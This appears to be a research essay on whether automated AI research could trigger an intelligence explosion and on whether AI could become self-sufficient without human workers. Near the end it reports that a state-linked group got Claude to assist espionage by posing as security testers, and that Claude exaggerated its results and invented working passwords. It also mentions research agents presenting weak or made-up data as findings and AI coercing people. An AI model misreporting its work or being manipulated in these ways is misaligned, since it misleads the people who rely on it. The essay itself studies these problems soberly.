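With a research team of fixed size, progress slows down whenever β is above zero, and studies of farming, semiconductors and AI software suggest that it is. But suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues assume that when A doubles, those chips can do twice as much research, because they run either twice as many AI researchers or better ones. L then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

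The table takes λ as 1 and supposes that the first doubling of A takes 12 months.

| Doubling of A | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| All four | 31 months | 48 months | 87 months |

With β at 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so an endless series of doublings would take about 41 months. Something would stop the series before then. Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can reach infinity at a definite date only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly to zero. He also describes growth that keeps speeding up without ever reaching such a date, which would still be worrying.

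If β is 1.5, progress slows down even when AI does all the research. Good's ultraintelligent machine could still exist and would design better machines, but each would take longer to design than the last. Fully automating AI research therefore would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, though people often assume it would.

### If the chips stay the same

So far, the model leaves out experiments. AI researchers need chips both to run on and to test their ideas, and testing takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its models. Most of the rest went into experiments.

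Suppose, in the favourable case with β at 0.5, that every researcher needs a fixed number of experiments, and that the experiments have to grow in step with the largest models because small ones no longer show what works. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, but the experiments grow by the same factor, so the company can't run more of them than before. Extra AI researchers would wait in a queue. L stops growing, and the doublings take 12, 17 and 24 months, as in the unfavourable case.

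In one intermediate case, researchers can partly make up for a shortage of experiments by thinking harder, so that doubling the number of researchers raises L by 41 per cent. The two forces then cancel out, and every doubling takes 12 months.

Nobody knows which case is closest to the truth. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that better software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but they find it unclear whether experiments have to grow that way. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when there is plenty of computing power and fairly small ones when there isn't, so an automated researcher limited to small experiments might have overlooked it.

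Cunningham and colleagues raise a similar worry. One study they cite found that algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year for models at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold for small ones. If better algorithms help only when run on ever more chips, progress will stop when the number of chips stops growing, however many artificial researchers there are. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more optimistic explanation. A company whose stock of chips is growing quickly has little reason to look for methods that work well on few chips, so there may be such methods that nobody has looked for.

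A real company would add chips over time. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and a company with a better model can earn more and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this second loop in a larger version of their model. This loop could keep an acceleration going when software alone could not, but it would be slower because it depends on customers, investors and chip factories.

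An acceleration could also start and then stop if AI is good at improving one part of the training process but can't help with another. For example, AI might speed up the low-level programs that run on the chips. If those programs already run at half the chips' theoretical maximum speed, AI can at most double their speed, and progress then depends on the part it can't improve. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Someone who measured the loop during a spurt would find that it sustained itself, even though it would later stop doing so.

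### What the returns seem to be

If research is fully automated, the loop speeds up when the ratio of λ to β, known as the returns to research, is above 1. Two researchers writing for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated this ratio from the history of three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report the two researchers' central estimates as between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three areas. But the ranges around those estimates are wide, running from 0.7 to 2.1 in the first area, 0.4 to 2.7 in the second and 1.1 to 3.2 in the third, so the data are compatible with a slowdown in the first two.

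Chan and colleagues calculate from the central estimates, which average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, that each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Better software currently doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Starting from that rate, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as it is now.

The calculation assumes that AI has taken over all the research and that nothing else slows progress. Training time would be an early obstacle, because the third doubling would take only 2.6 months and a training run for a leading model can take three months or more. The paper suggests that companies could keep improving a model they have already trained, and that more efficient training would take less time. Both are plausible, but the authors admit that they don't know how much either could help.

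The estimate of λ is also suspiciously high. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress more than twice as fast, but Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate each other's work. Most likely, some of the progress credited to researchers came from something else that was growing at the same time, probably computing power. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this problem would make the returns look higher than they are.

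Other errors could make the estimates too high or too low. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in an area, which misses work done in neighbouring fields or never published. Its estimates also leave out most improvements made after pre-training, which would make the true returns higher. Economists have tested models of this kind on growth of a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether they still work when the research workforce doubles every few months.

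Cunningham and colleagues use a simpler method. If progress has been steady, the returns equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume efficiency has tripled each year, and so has effort, which for them includes computing power as well as people. The returns are then exactly 1, on the border between progress speeding up and slowing down. But they also list an estimate that efficiency has risen tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. With the same growth in effort, the returns would then be about 2.1.

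*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (Forethought, 2025), helped start this line of research. Cunningham and colleagues say their estimates for AI software also imply that progress would slow if AI did not feed back into research. Eth and Davidson later co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, and Parker Whitfill worked on both the Epoch AI estimates and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Because a handful of people using much the same data produced nearly all of these numbers, their agreement on a range of roughly 1 to 2 is weaker evidence than it looks.

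### How much of the research AI already does

All these calculations assume full automation, which no company has reached. Anthropic says it has moved a long way towards it, since Claude already writes most of its code. Chan and colleagues report a more informative figure from Anthropic, the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. It rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to do the rating, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, but only a very large error could account for the whole rise.

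Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A company that is short of chips is unlikely to do this unless it thinks the models are useful. But OpenAI didn't say what the share was, so it may have been tiny to begin with.

Outside the companies, the best-known measure is METR's time horizon. According to Chan and colleagues, it doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continued, by mid-2028 AI would be able to complete projects that take a person several months. But METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The projection therefore starts from a level that METR can no longer measure well and extends it perhaps fiftyfold.

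Time horizons also come from tasks with a clear measure of success, and AI does very well on these. Agents have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model, and at using a weaker model to train a stronger one. But in much of AI research, somebody first has to decide what to measure.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of work directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and computing power for experiments. The agent could not look up the answers because they weren't on the web. The original authors then graded what it wrote as if reviewing for the conference.

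Both papers were rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to the ones the human researchers had pursued. But they then tested these ideas on small datasets, some of which they had made up, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They were instructed to have other AI systems review their drafts, and in dozens of rounds those systems never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

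Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it failed in nearly all the same ways.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work and had already answered the question in their own way. There was also no human comparison. The original authors had taken months, and a good researcher with only six days might have been rejected too. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan had argued before that AI would not run away, so they had a stake in the result, although researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities also took part. These limitations could explain the agents' scores more easily than their habits. A person who was repeatedly told that a study was inadequate, and who still had days and money left, would probably have changed it.

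It is less clear how much this matters to the loop. An agent that can't write a good conference paper might still find many small ways to make training cheaper, and the savings add up. If most progress comes from such improvements, the loop could become strong while AI remained a poor scientist. If progress depends on a few ideas as important as the transformer, the failures that Kirgis and colleagues describe are in the skills the loop most needs.

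### Has progress sped up?

If AI were already driving its own improvement, progress should be getting faster. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year. The rate did not change as Claude went from writing a few per cent of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

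AI may be helping research even if progress follows a straight line, because research may be getting harder and progress might have slowed without that help. Part of the rise also has nothing to do with AI doing research, since companies were adding people and chips over the same period, with staff at the leading ones growing two- to threefold a year. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, and that a loop can start to feed on itself before anyone sees an acceleration. Finding out whether the loop sustains itself therefore requires measuring the loop's strength as well as the speed of progress.

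Cunningham and colleagues attempt this with the same index. From data on many models, they estimate that a gain of about 15 per cent in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by one point. They assume that the returns to research are 1, meaning that this gain takes 15 per cent more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

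To see how close companies are to the threshold, they use a survey of Anthropic's staff from the system card published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Staff estimated that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

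Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, although they seem to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and even if it were correct, it would fall short of the threshold. In a METR survey from May 2026, technical workers reported only 1.4-fold to twofold gains. Even an accurate figure for staff would overstate the effect on research as a whole, because much of the cost of research is computing power and AI doesn't make the chips faster.

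Their conclusion is reasonable, but different inputs could easily change it, and they themselves call the calibration "very rough". If efficiency has really risen tenfold a year, as one of their sources estimates, then the returns are about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15 to about 7 per cent, below their estimate for Anthropic. Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those would have been worth about 19 per cent, above the 15 per cent threshold. The same calculation with a twofold gain gives 9 per cent.

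Ramez Naam, the software engineer who thinks that machines designing machines would be a smaller change than it seems, estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, less than a doubling in its strength would be enough.

The companies' own researchers and their critics disagree just as widely about how a faster workforce affects progress. Anthropic estimated that its staff would have to become about ten times more productive than they are now, or roughly 40 times as productive as without AI, before overall progress doubled in speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that speeding up the staff's work fivefold would be enough. If that guess is right and the staff are already four times as productive with AI,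 as they report, Anthropic should be close to doubling its pace. It has found no lasting sign of that, so either the staff overestimate how much Claude helps them or progress depends less on their work than Redwood Research supposes. The first is easier to believe, because the fourfold figure is self-reported and critics also treat it as doubtful.

An acceleration might also be hard to notice from outside. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones useful in the rest of the economy. AI might improve very quickly at optimising code, mathematics and other work that a program can check, but only slowly at running a hospital or a chip factory. They think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would still be risky, because AI might also improve quickly at breaking into computer systems, where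 a program can check whether an attempt succeeded.

### What AI researchers expect

Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, are more alarmed by much the same evidence. Citing Cunningham and colleagues, they accept that AI's contribution has not reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are approaching it. They expect companies to automate most, and perhaps all, AI research within a few years.

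Their best reason for taking this seriously is the size of the workforce that would follow. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one test, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. At that rate, ten trillion tokens would do the daily work of 20 million researchers. Their estimate allows for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies now employ thousands. It assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models. It also leaves out the quality of the work, and 20 million researchers with the faults of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested would mostly produce bad papers.

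Some of the paper's authors work for companies that are trying to automate research and that profit when people believe they will succeed. But the paper asks governments to make those companies disclose more and to consider limits on how fast they automate, which would be an odd request if the aim were publicity. The paper is also cautious, calling the evidence on diminishing returns limited and the evidence on computing power mixed. It says there is no direct evidence on how much time-consuming steps such as training runs would slow progress.

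In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, so many of the worried researchers were also sceptical. Computing power was the limit they mentioned most often, in 11 interviews. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be the harder part for AI. That expectation held up a year later, when Kirgis and colleagues tested agents that did well at the engineering but badly at judging which results were worth having.

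Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be wrong. Academics pointed out that companies have investors to impress, and one said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked looking like a crackpot. Company researchers know more about the newest models, but they also choose to work at these companies partly because they believe in the models, so the difference in opinion is weak evidence for either view.

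The 25 participants are not a fair sample of AI researchers either. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom had published on self-improvement or attended workshops about it. Those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't. The reasons participants gave are more useful than the counts.

It also recorded what would change participants' minds. One wanted to see AI complete a 40-hour task, and thought this might be five doublings away. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview did better on an optimisation problem than human researchers who had 40 hours to work on it. This result came quickly, though the test is easier than 40 hours of ordinary research. Another participant wanted AI to make researchers ten times as productive, which nobody has credibly reported.

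Forecasts have varied a good deal, and the three here are of different things. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the combined growth in computing power and algorithms would triple in speed by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record at predicting events) gave an 8 per cent chance. Clark said in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system needn't speed anything up, as the case with β at 1.5 shows. By November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references.

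### The missing experiment

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that existing evidence, including benchmarks, isn't good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that it may be hard to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance. Almost everything outsiders know comes from what AI companies choose to publish. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies track, among other things, how their researchers spend their time and how much of their research budget goes to computing rather than people.

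Cunningham and colleagues divide the strength of the loop into three parts: how much efficiency improves with more research effort, how much more research a better model makes possible, and how much a model improves with better algorithms. Existing data give rough values for the first and third. A company could make the first estimate more precise by publishing how quickly its efficiency has risen since 2024 and how it divides its spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues say there is almost no evidence about the second, because productivity studies compare people who use AI with people who don't, while the loop depends on the difference between one model and the next.

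One proposed test is a randomised trial. An AI company could give its newest model to some research teams, chosen by lot, and the previous model to the others, with the same number of people and chips in each team. After a few months, it would compare how much computing power each group's methods saved in training a model of a given ability. Lines of code would be a poor measure, since a team can write eight times as much code without finding a better method. The company would also have to try the best methods from each group on a large model, in case they worked only on small ones.

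Such a trial would be expensive, and a company in a race might not want to keep its best model from half of its researchers for months. Teams would also talk to each other. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but they would show whether the people closest to the work think a shortage of chips or of researchers is holding it back.

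The company would have to repeat the trial with each new model, because the value of a better model seems to rise from one generation to the next. It would then multiply each result by the other two parts of the loop. The loop would be sustaining itself if the product rose above 1 and stayed there for several models in a row, with the number of chips held fixed. If the product stayed below 1, AI progress would still depend on a growing supply of people and chips.

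## Could AI systems keep going without human workers?

Even if AI research sustained itself, it would run on chips that people make, in buildings that people repair. AI could become independent of those people to very different degrees. A program might copy itself to other computers without permission, and the UK AI Security Institute has found that models are getting better at the steps this takes, at least in simplified tests. A program that spread to a thousand rented servers would still depend heavily on people, because every copy would stop when the servers wore out. An industry might need only a few workers, or none. If it needed none, it would pass Ajeya Cotra's test of self-sufficiency and could go on making more AI if every human died.

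### Cotra's forecast

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She thinks AI systems could probably carry on for centuries if a plague killed everyone in early 2036. She doesn't claim that today's systems have the abilities they would need. For a while they could run more copies of themselves by making their software more efficient. Eventually they would have to build more chips and power plants, find new materials when old sources ran out, and protect themselves against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

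Her forecast starts with software. In Planned Obsolescence she guesses that within a couple of years AI will be able to do AI research without people, but only barely. About two years after that, she expects that removing the AI would hurt research more than removing the people, and a year later people would only get in the way. In an interview with 80,000 Hours she predicted that AI would probably beat the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. Such systems could have people build robots for them, and within perhaps a year or two the robots could do all the work of making more AI.

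Cotra lets her test depend on deployment as well as ability because she expects little delay between the two. She thinks AI companies, chip plants and their suppliers will race to automate as soon as they can, and that regulation, habit and physical obstacles will delay them by at most a couple of years. The AI industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology, and AI companies could take over the work of slow suppliers. This describes AI laboratories well but fits electricity companies less well, since governments regulate those nearly everywhere. A mine's owner may also gain little by replacing the last few workers.

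Machines also still depend heavily on people. Planned Obsolescence points out that no major part of the economy would produce anything today if all the people left. Even in farming, where yields would fall by well over 90 per cent without machines, the machines would produce nothing without farmers.

### Hands, brains and worn-out elbows

Timothy B. Lee, who debated the forecast with Cotra, gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never comes. He argues mostly from precedent. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's wheeled food-delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and he suspects that repairs and thin margins are part of the reason. Ten years ago Waymo's self-driving software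 handled 99 per cent of cases correctly, but it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99 per cent would take. The software basically works now, but Waymo still needs years to build cars and get permits.

Cotra, by contrast, thinks the cars' main problem was software, and that humanoid robots have the same problem. If so, a much better model could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are inadequate too, because a human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it.

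Some old evidence favours Cotra. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, notes that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks that have no sense of touch, and that operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. Crude hands can evidently do skilled work if they are intelligently controlled. But Binder also says that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present, so these arms could not compete with a worker on the spot.

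Independent tests of the robots' software are rare, partly because they are expensive to run, as *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains. One exception is PhAIL, a public test in which a robot arm with a simple gripper moves items from one box to another. *Introducing PhAIL* describes hundreds of runs for each of four models, with an operator who doesn't know which model is running. According to *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), the best of the four worked at 5 per cent of a person's pace in April 2026, and the robots went only about four minutes between requests for help.

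If each request takes a helper one minute, one person could look after five such robots, which together would move a quarter of what that person could move by hand. The four models were all open-source, and companies may have better ones that they have not released.

The makers' own trials look much better. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a production line where a robot tapped holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with 18 for a worker. *Siemens and NVIDIA test a humanoid robot that works 8 hours in a factory* (2026), in the Bulgarian newspaper Banker, reports that a humanoid in a Siemens plant in Germany moved about 60 containers an hour for more than eight hours without help and completed over 90 per cent of its tasks. If each container was one task, it may still have failed up to six times an hour.

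Maxam (2026) reports in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* that the robots' success rate rose from 90.2 per cent in March to 98 per cent in July. Their failure rate fell about fivefold in those four months, but it would have to fall another 200-fold to reach Lee's 99.99 per cent. The Chinese company AgiBot claims in Lebanon24's *Chinese robots carry out tens of thousands of tasks inside a factory* that its robots have already reached that rate over 60,000 inspection and material-handling tasks, which would mean about six failures. The robots worked for some 64 hours over six days, or only about 11 hours a day.

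AgiBot's robots did less well in a less orderly setting. In November 2026, six of them ran a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours (TechSpot, *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store*, 2026). They completed 1,730 tasks, or 12 per robot per hour, including 683 greetings to customers. Two of the six failed the assessment, one of them a cleaning robot that came across a full bin, left its route and ended up outside the shop. It is unclear from the published account whether people helped, charged or repaired the robots.

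These results suggest that robots can become very reliable at one task in one place but have difficulty with anything else. Lou Lingtong, whose company makes robots for clothing factories, told Xinhua that humanoids do single steps well but can't run a whole production flow without people, although he has a commercial interest in saying they can. He expects factories to test robots on single steps until 2028, and to begin coordinating them across several tasks on a larger scale between 2028 and 2030.

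None of these trials lasted long enough to test Lee's other objection, that robots wear out. A human body can work for decades, but a robot whose elbow motor fails every week is not worth buying, however good its hands are.

Whether robots could sustain themselves depends largely on how much work a robot does between breakdowns compared with how much work each repair takes. If a robot works for 100 hours before it fails, and other robots need 10 hours to repair it and make the spare part, repairs use up a tenth of the robots' labour. If each repair took more than 100 hours, the robots would break down faster than they could repair one another, even if they did no other work. At present people do the repairs, and a robotics professor told Xinhua that wider use of humanoids would create more jobs in maintenance and debugging.

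### How many robots there are

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They distrust the trend because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Morgan Stanley, as quoted by Lebanon24, counted no more than 12,000 actual sales.

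Ordinary industrial robots are far more common. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, reports in *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026) that factories had a record 5 million of them in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before. But even in South Korea, which is among the most automated countries, manufacturing still has about eight employees for each robot (1,220 robots per 10,000 employees; IFR, 2026).

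Denain and Rivière think that if robots became able to do most manual work by the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The scarcest part would be the reducer, a set of gears that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. Suppliers now make enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, though they could expand production. Making 10 million humanoids a year would also take 40,000 to 120,000 human factory workers.

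Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. At 10 million a year, building 100 million would take ten years even if output stopped growing, so these estimates fit the fast end of his range. He and Cotra disagree much more about when a good prototype will exist.

### From a running model back to the mine

Cotra wants someone to map everything that AI production needs and count the people involved. In her debate with Lee, she guessed that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems going, and Lee didn't object.

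When a part burns out in a server running a model, software can detect the fault and move the model to another machine, but a technician normally replaces the part. The server's electricity comes from a grid that computers balance from second to second, while crews mend the lines and replace the transformers. Other crews climb poles and move through crawl spaces to connect the fibre-optic cables.

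The spare part contains chips. Lee assumes that machines already do most of the routine work in the plants that make them, and that people stay mainly for occasional repairs. Automation can even increase the need for workers, since Texas Instruments wanted 800 technicians at its plant to program robots.

Lee's main doubt about the chip plants concerns tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

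Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work while the experts are still there, because automating it is profitable. She also argues that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error. This second reply depends on how long the existing chips last, because the AI would be wearing them out while it learned to make new ones.

They also disagreed about how profitable it would be to automate chip plants. Lee pointed out that a plant without people saves wages but may not make chips any faster. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more plants, since TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. Clara Collier, the debate's moderator, had added that efforts to bring chipmaking back to America are short of trained people. Lee accepted that more plants would be profitable and that companies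 will try to automate the work. Companies therefore have a strong motive to automate chip plants, though Lee suspects that the need for unwritten expertise limits the plants more than a shortage of workers does.

The companies that supply the chip plants may have less reason to automate. According to the Society for Linguistic Anthropology's *Pay no attention to those engineers behind the curtain* (2025), TSMC uses diamond saws from Japan, sand from Brazil and North Carolina, and lithography machines from the Netherlands. Specialists assemble the lithography machines and visit customers to install and service them. The chemical works that supply acids and gases are largely automated, but people are on hand for maintenance and leaks. Some large mines use driverless trucks, but people repair the trucks. Waymo's taxis have no drivers, but Lee expects a self-driving lorry to need somebody to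 unload it. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, he says, somebody has to be in Chile to do the 1 per cent of the work that the machines can't.

The supply chain is also circular, because chips depend on the mine and the mine's trucks contain chips. NASA's team ran into the same problem when it tried to list every part its lunar factory would need.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do these jobs, rather than a special robot trained for each one, just as language models learned coding, conversation and history together from one broad collection of data. Her case therefore depends on robots handling tasks they weren't trained on, which is what they did worst in 2026.

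### A robot economy that doubles every year

If machines could do all this work, the supply of workers would no longer limit growth. In *The industrial explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought estimated that all existing machinery would take roughly a year to double if it did nothing but mine materials and build more machinery.

Binder reached a similar figure with more detailed data. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* uses American government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, along with how much equipment each has and how fast it wears out. From these he calculated the fastest the economy could grow if it reinvested everything, a rate economists name after von Neumann. With robots at $30,000 each and factories running at emergency capacity, the economy would double in about 11 months. If robots cost ten times as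 much, labour needed ten times as much computing power and factories kept their present hours, doubling would take just over two years.

The present economy grows much more slowly because a new factory is useless without workers to staff it. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot doing the work of someone paid $30 an hour, day and night, would pay for itself in six weeks. If the robot worked at 5 per cent of a person's pace, like the best model in the PhAIL test, it would take more than two years, not counting the wages of the person who helps it.

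Raw materials would not slow growth much, because mining is only about 1 per cent of output. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Growth would also be slower at first. Binder expects total production to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation about four.

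Several readers of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* thought the supply of the most advanced chips would be the bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small share of all the equipment the economy needs. That share is measured in dollars, though, and a missing cheap part can stop a production line as completely as a missing expensive one. His stronger point is that a larger chip industry could make up for long construction times. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* raises the separate problem that complex equipment takes a great deal of skilled labour to produce, so design and coordination might limit growth more than the supply of steel. Binder assumes that AI can do all human work, including design, but that is a large assumption.

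Some tasks might also be hard to automate. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is a good argument about growth, but that economy would fail Cotra's test because it would still stop if the people died.

Binder says economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. His doubling times show how much depends on whether those economists are right, but they are not evidence that robots will be able to do the work.

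### A thousand people or none

Cotra asked Lee whether AI might need only a thousand unskilled people long before it could do without people entirely. They would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them what to do. Lee agreed that this kind of arrangement could work a decade or more before robots replaced everyone, if people would put up with it. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, because the remaining jobs are scattered across the world's mines, forests and crawl spaces. The number matters to Cotra because a few thousand people are few enough for an AI to coerce or recruit.

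AI might also become self-sufficient with hardly any robots. Cotra imagines superintelligent systems directing laboratory work to build microscopic, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Living things show that fast copying is possible, and a reader of *The industrial explosion* noted that fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days. Lee doesn't rule out such machines, but he thinks they could take decades to develop. He compares the problem to flight, where engineers have built airliners but are nowhere near building a bird that lands on a branch. Neither has much evidence, and this possibility makes Cotra's forecast harder to test, because a count of robots would not show progress towards it.

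Cotra and Lee accept similar signs of progress on the route through robots. Cotra would watch how fast robot hands improve, how many humanoid robots manufacturers make and how much work machines take over in chip plants and power stations. If general-purpose robotics made no progress for a few years, she would move her forecast later. Lee would watch how many humanoids there are, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. Cheap, reliable humanoids would worry him even if they had poor hands, because people could fit other machines with bigger knobs for the robots to use. If specialised robots improved quickly but humanoids stayed rare, he would conclude that people were still doing the last 1 per cent of the work.

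The number of humanoid robots is a poor sign, for now, of whether AI systems could keep going without human workers, because so many buyers want the robots for research or display. It would be more useful to know how many are still working a year after a factory bought them, how often they needed help, and whether that help came from a person or another machine.

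## Does serious harm need a person who intends it?

An AI system can cause serious harm long before it can run without human workers. People once had only thought experiments, such as Wiener's bottle factory, for judging whether someone has to intend the harm, but since 2025 there have been real cases to examine. In one well-documented case, people used AI to spy. In several others, AI agents trying to pass a test caused harm that nobody intended.

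### Spies with an AI model

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity that the company noticed in mid-September 2025 and traced to a group it labelled GTG-1002. The group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company had "high confidence" that the group worked for the Chinese state. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the group got into a few of them.

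Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of a spying operation independently, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. They got Claude to cooperate by pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. The intention to spy was therefore entirely human. The spies saved 80 to 90 per cent of the labour but remained in charge.

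Some security researchers outside Anthropic doubted that Claude had worked so independently, and complained that the company had published too little technical detail for anyone to check. Anthropic admitted that Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. These doubts are about how much the AI contributed, and they don't affect the question of intention, since nobody suggests that Claude started the campaign.

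### Novices in a laboratory

A state's spies presumably already include skilled hackers. For the worst kinds of misuse, such as an engineered pandemic, it matters more whether AI can give dangerous skills to people who lack them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial that gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks and let some of them use AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it.

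The leading models of the time beat experts on written tests about laboratory methods, so this was a surprisingly poor result. Hong and colleagues point out that written tests do not measure manual skill. Such tests also don't show whether a beginner knows what to ask or can follow the answer through weeks of work.

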